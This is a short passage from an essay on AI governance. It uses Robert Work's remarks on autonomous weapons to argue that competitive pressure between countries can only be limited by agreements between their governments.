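Neither question identifies who should act when competition is the main cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons could fail dangerously. He thought the United States would build them only "if it turns out our adversaries do" and it found itself at a disadvantage. Better engineers could make those weapons more reliable, but they couldn't remove the pressure to keep up with adversaries. A legislature can change the incentives for everyone in a country at once,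 but nobody has that authority over rival countries, so their governments would have to agree on limits themselves.
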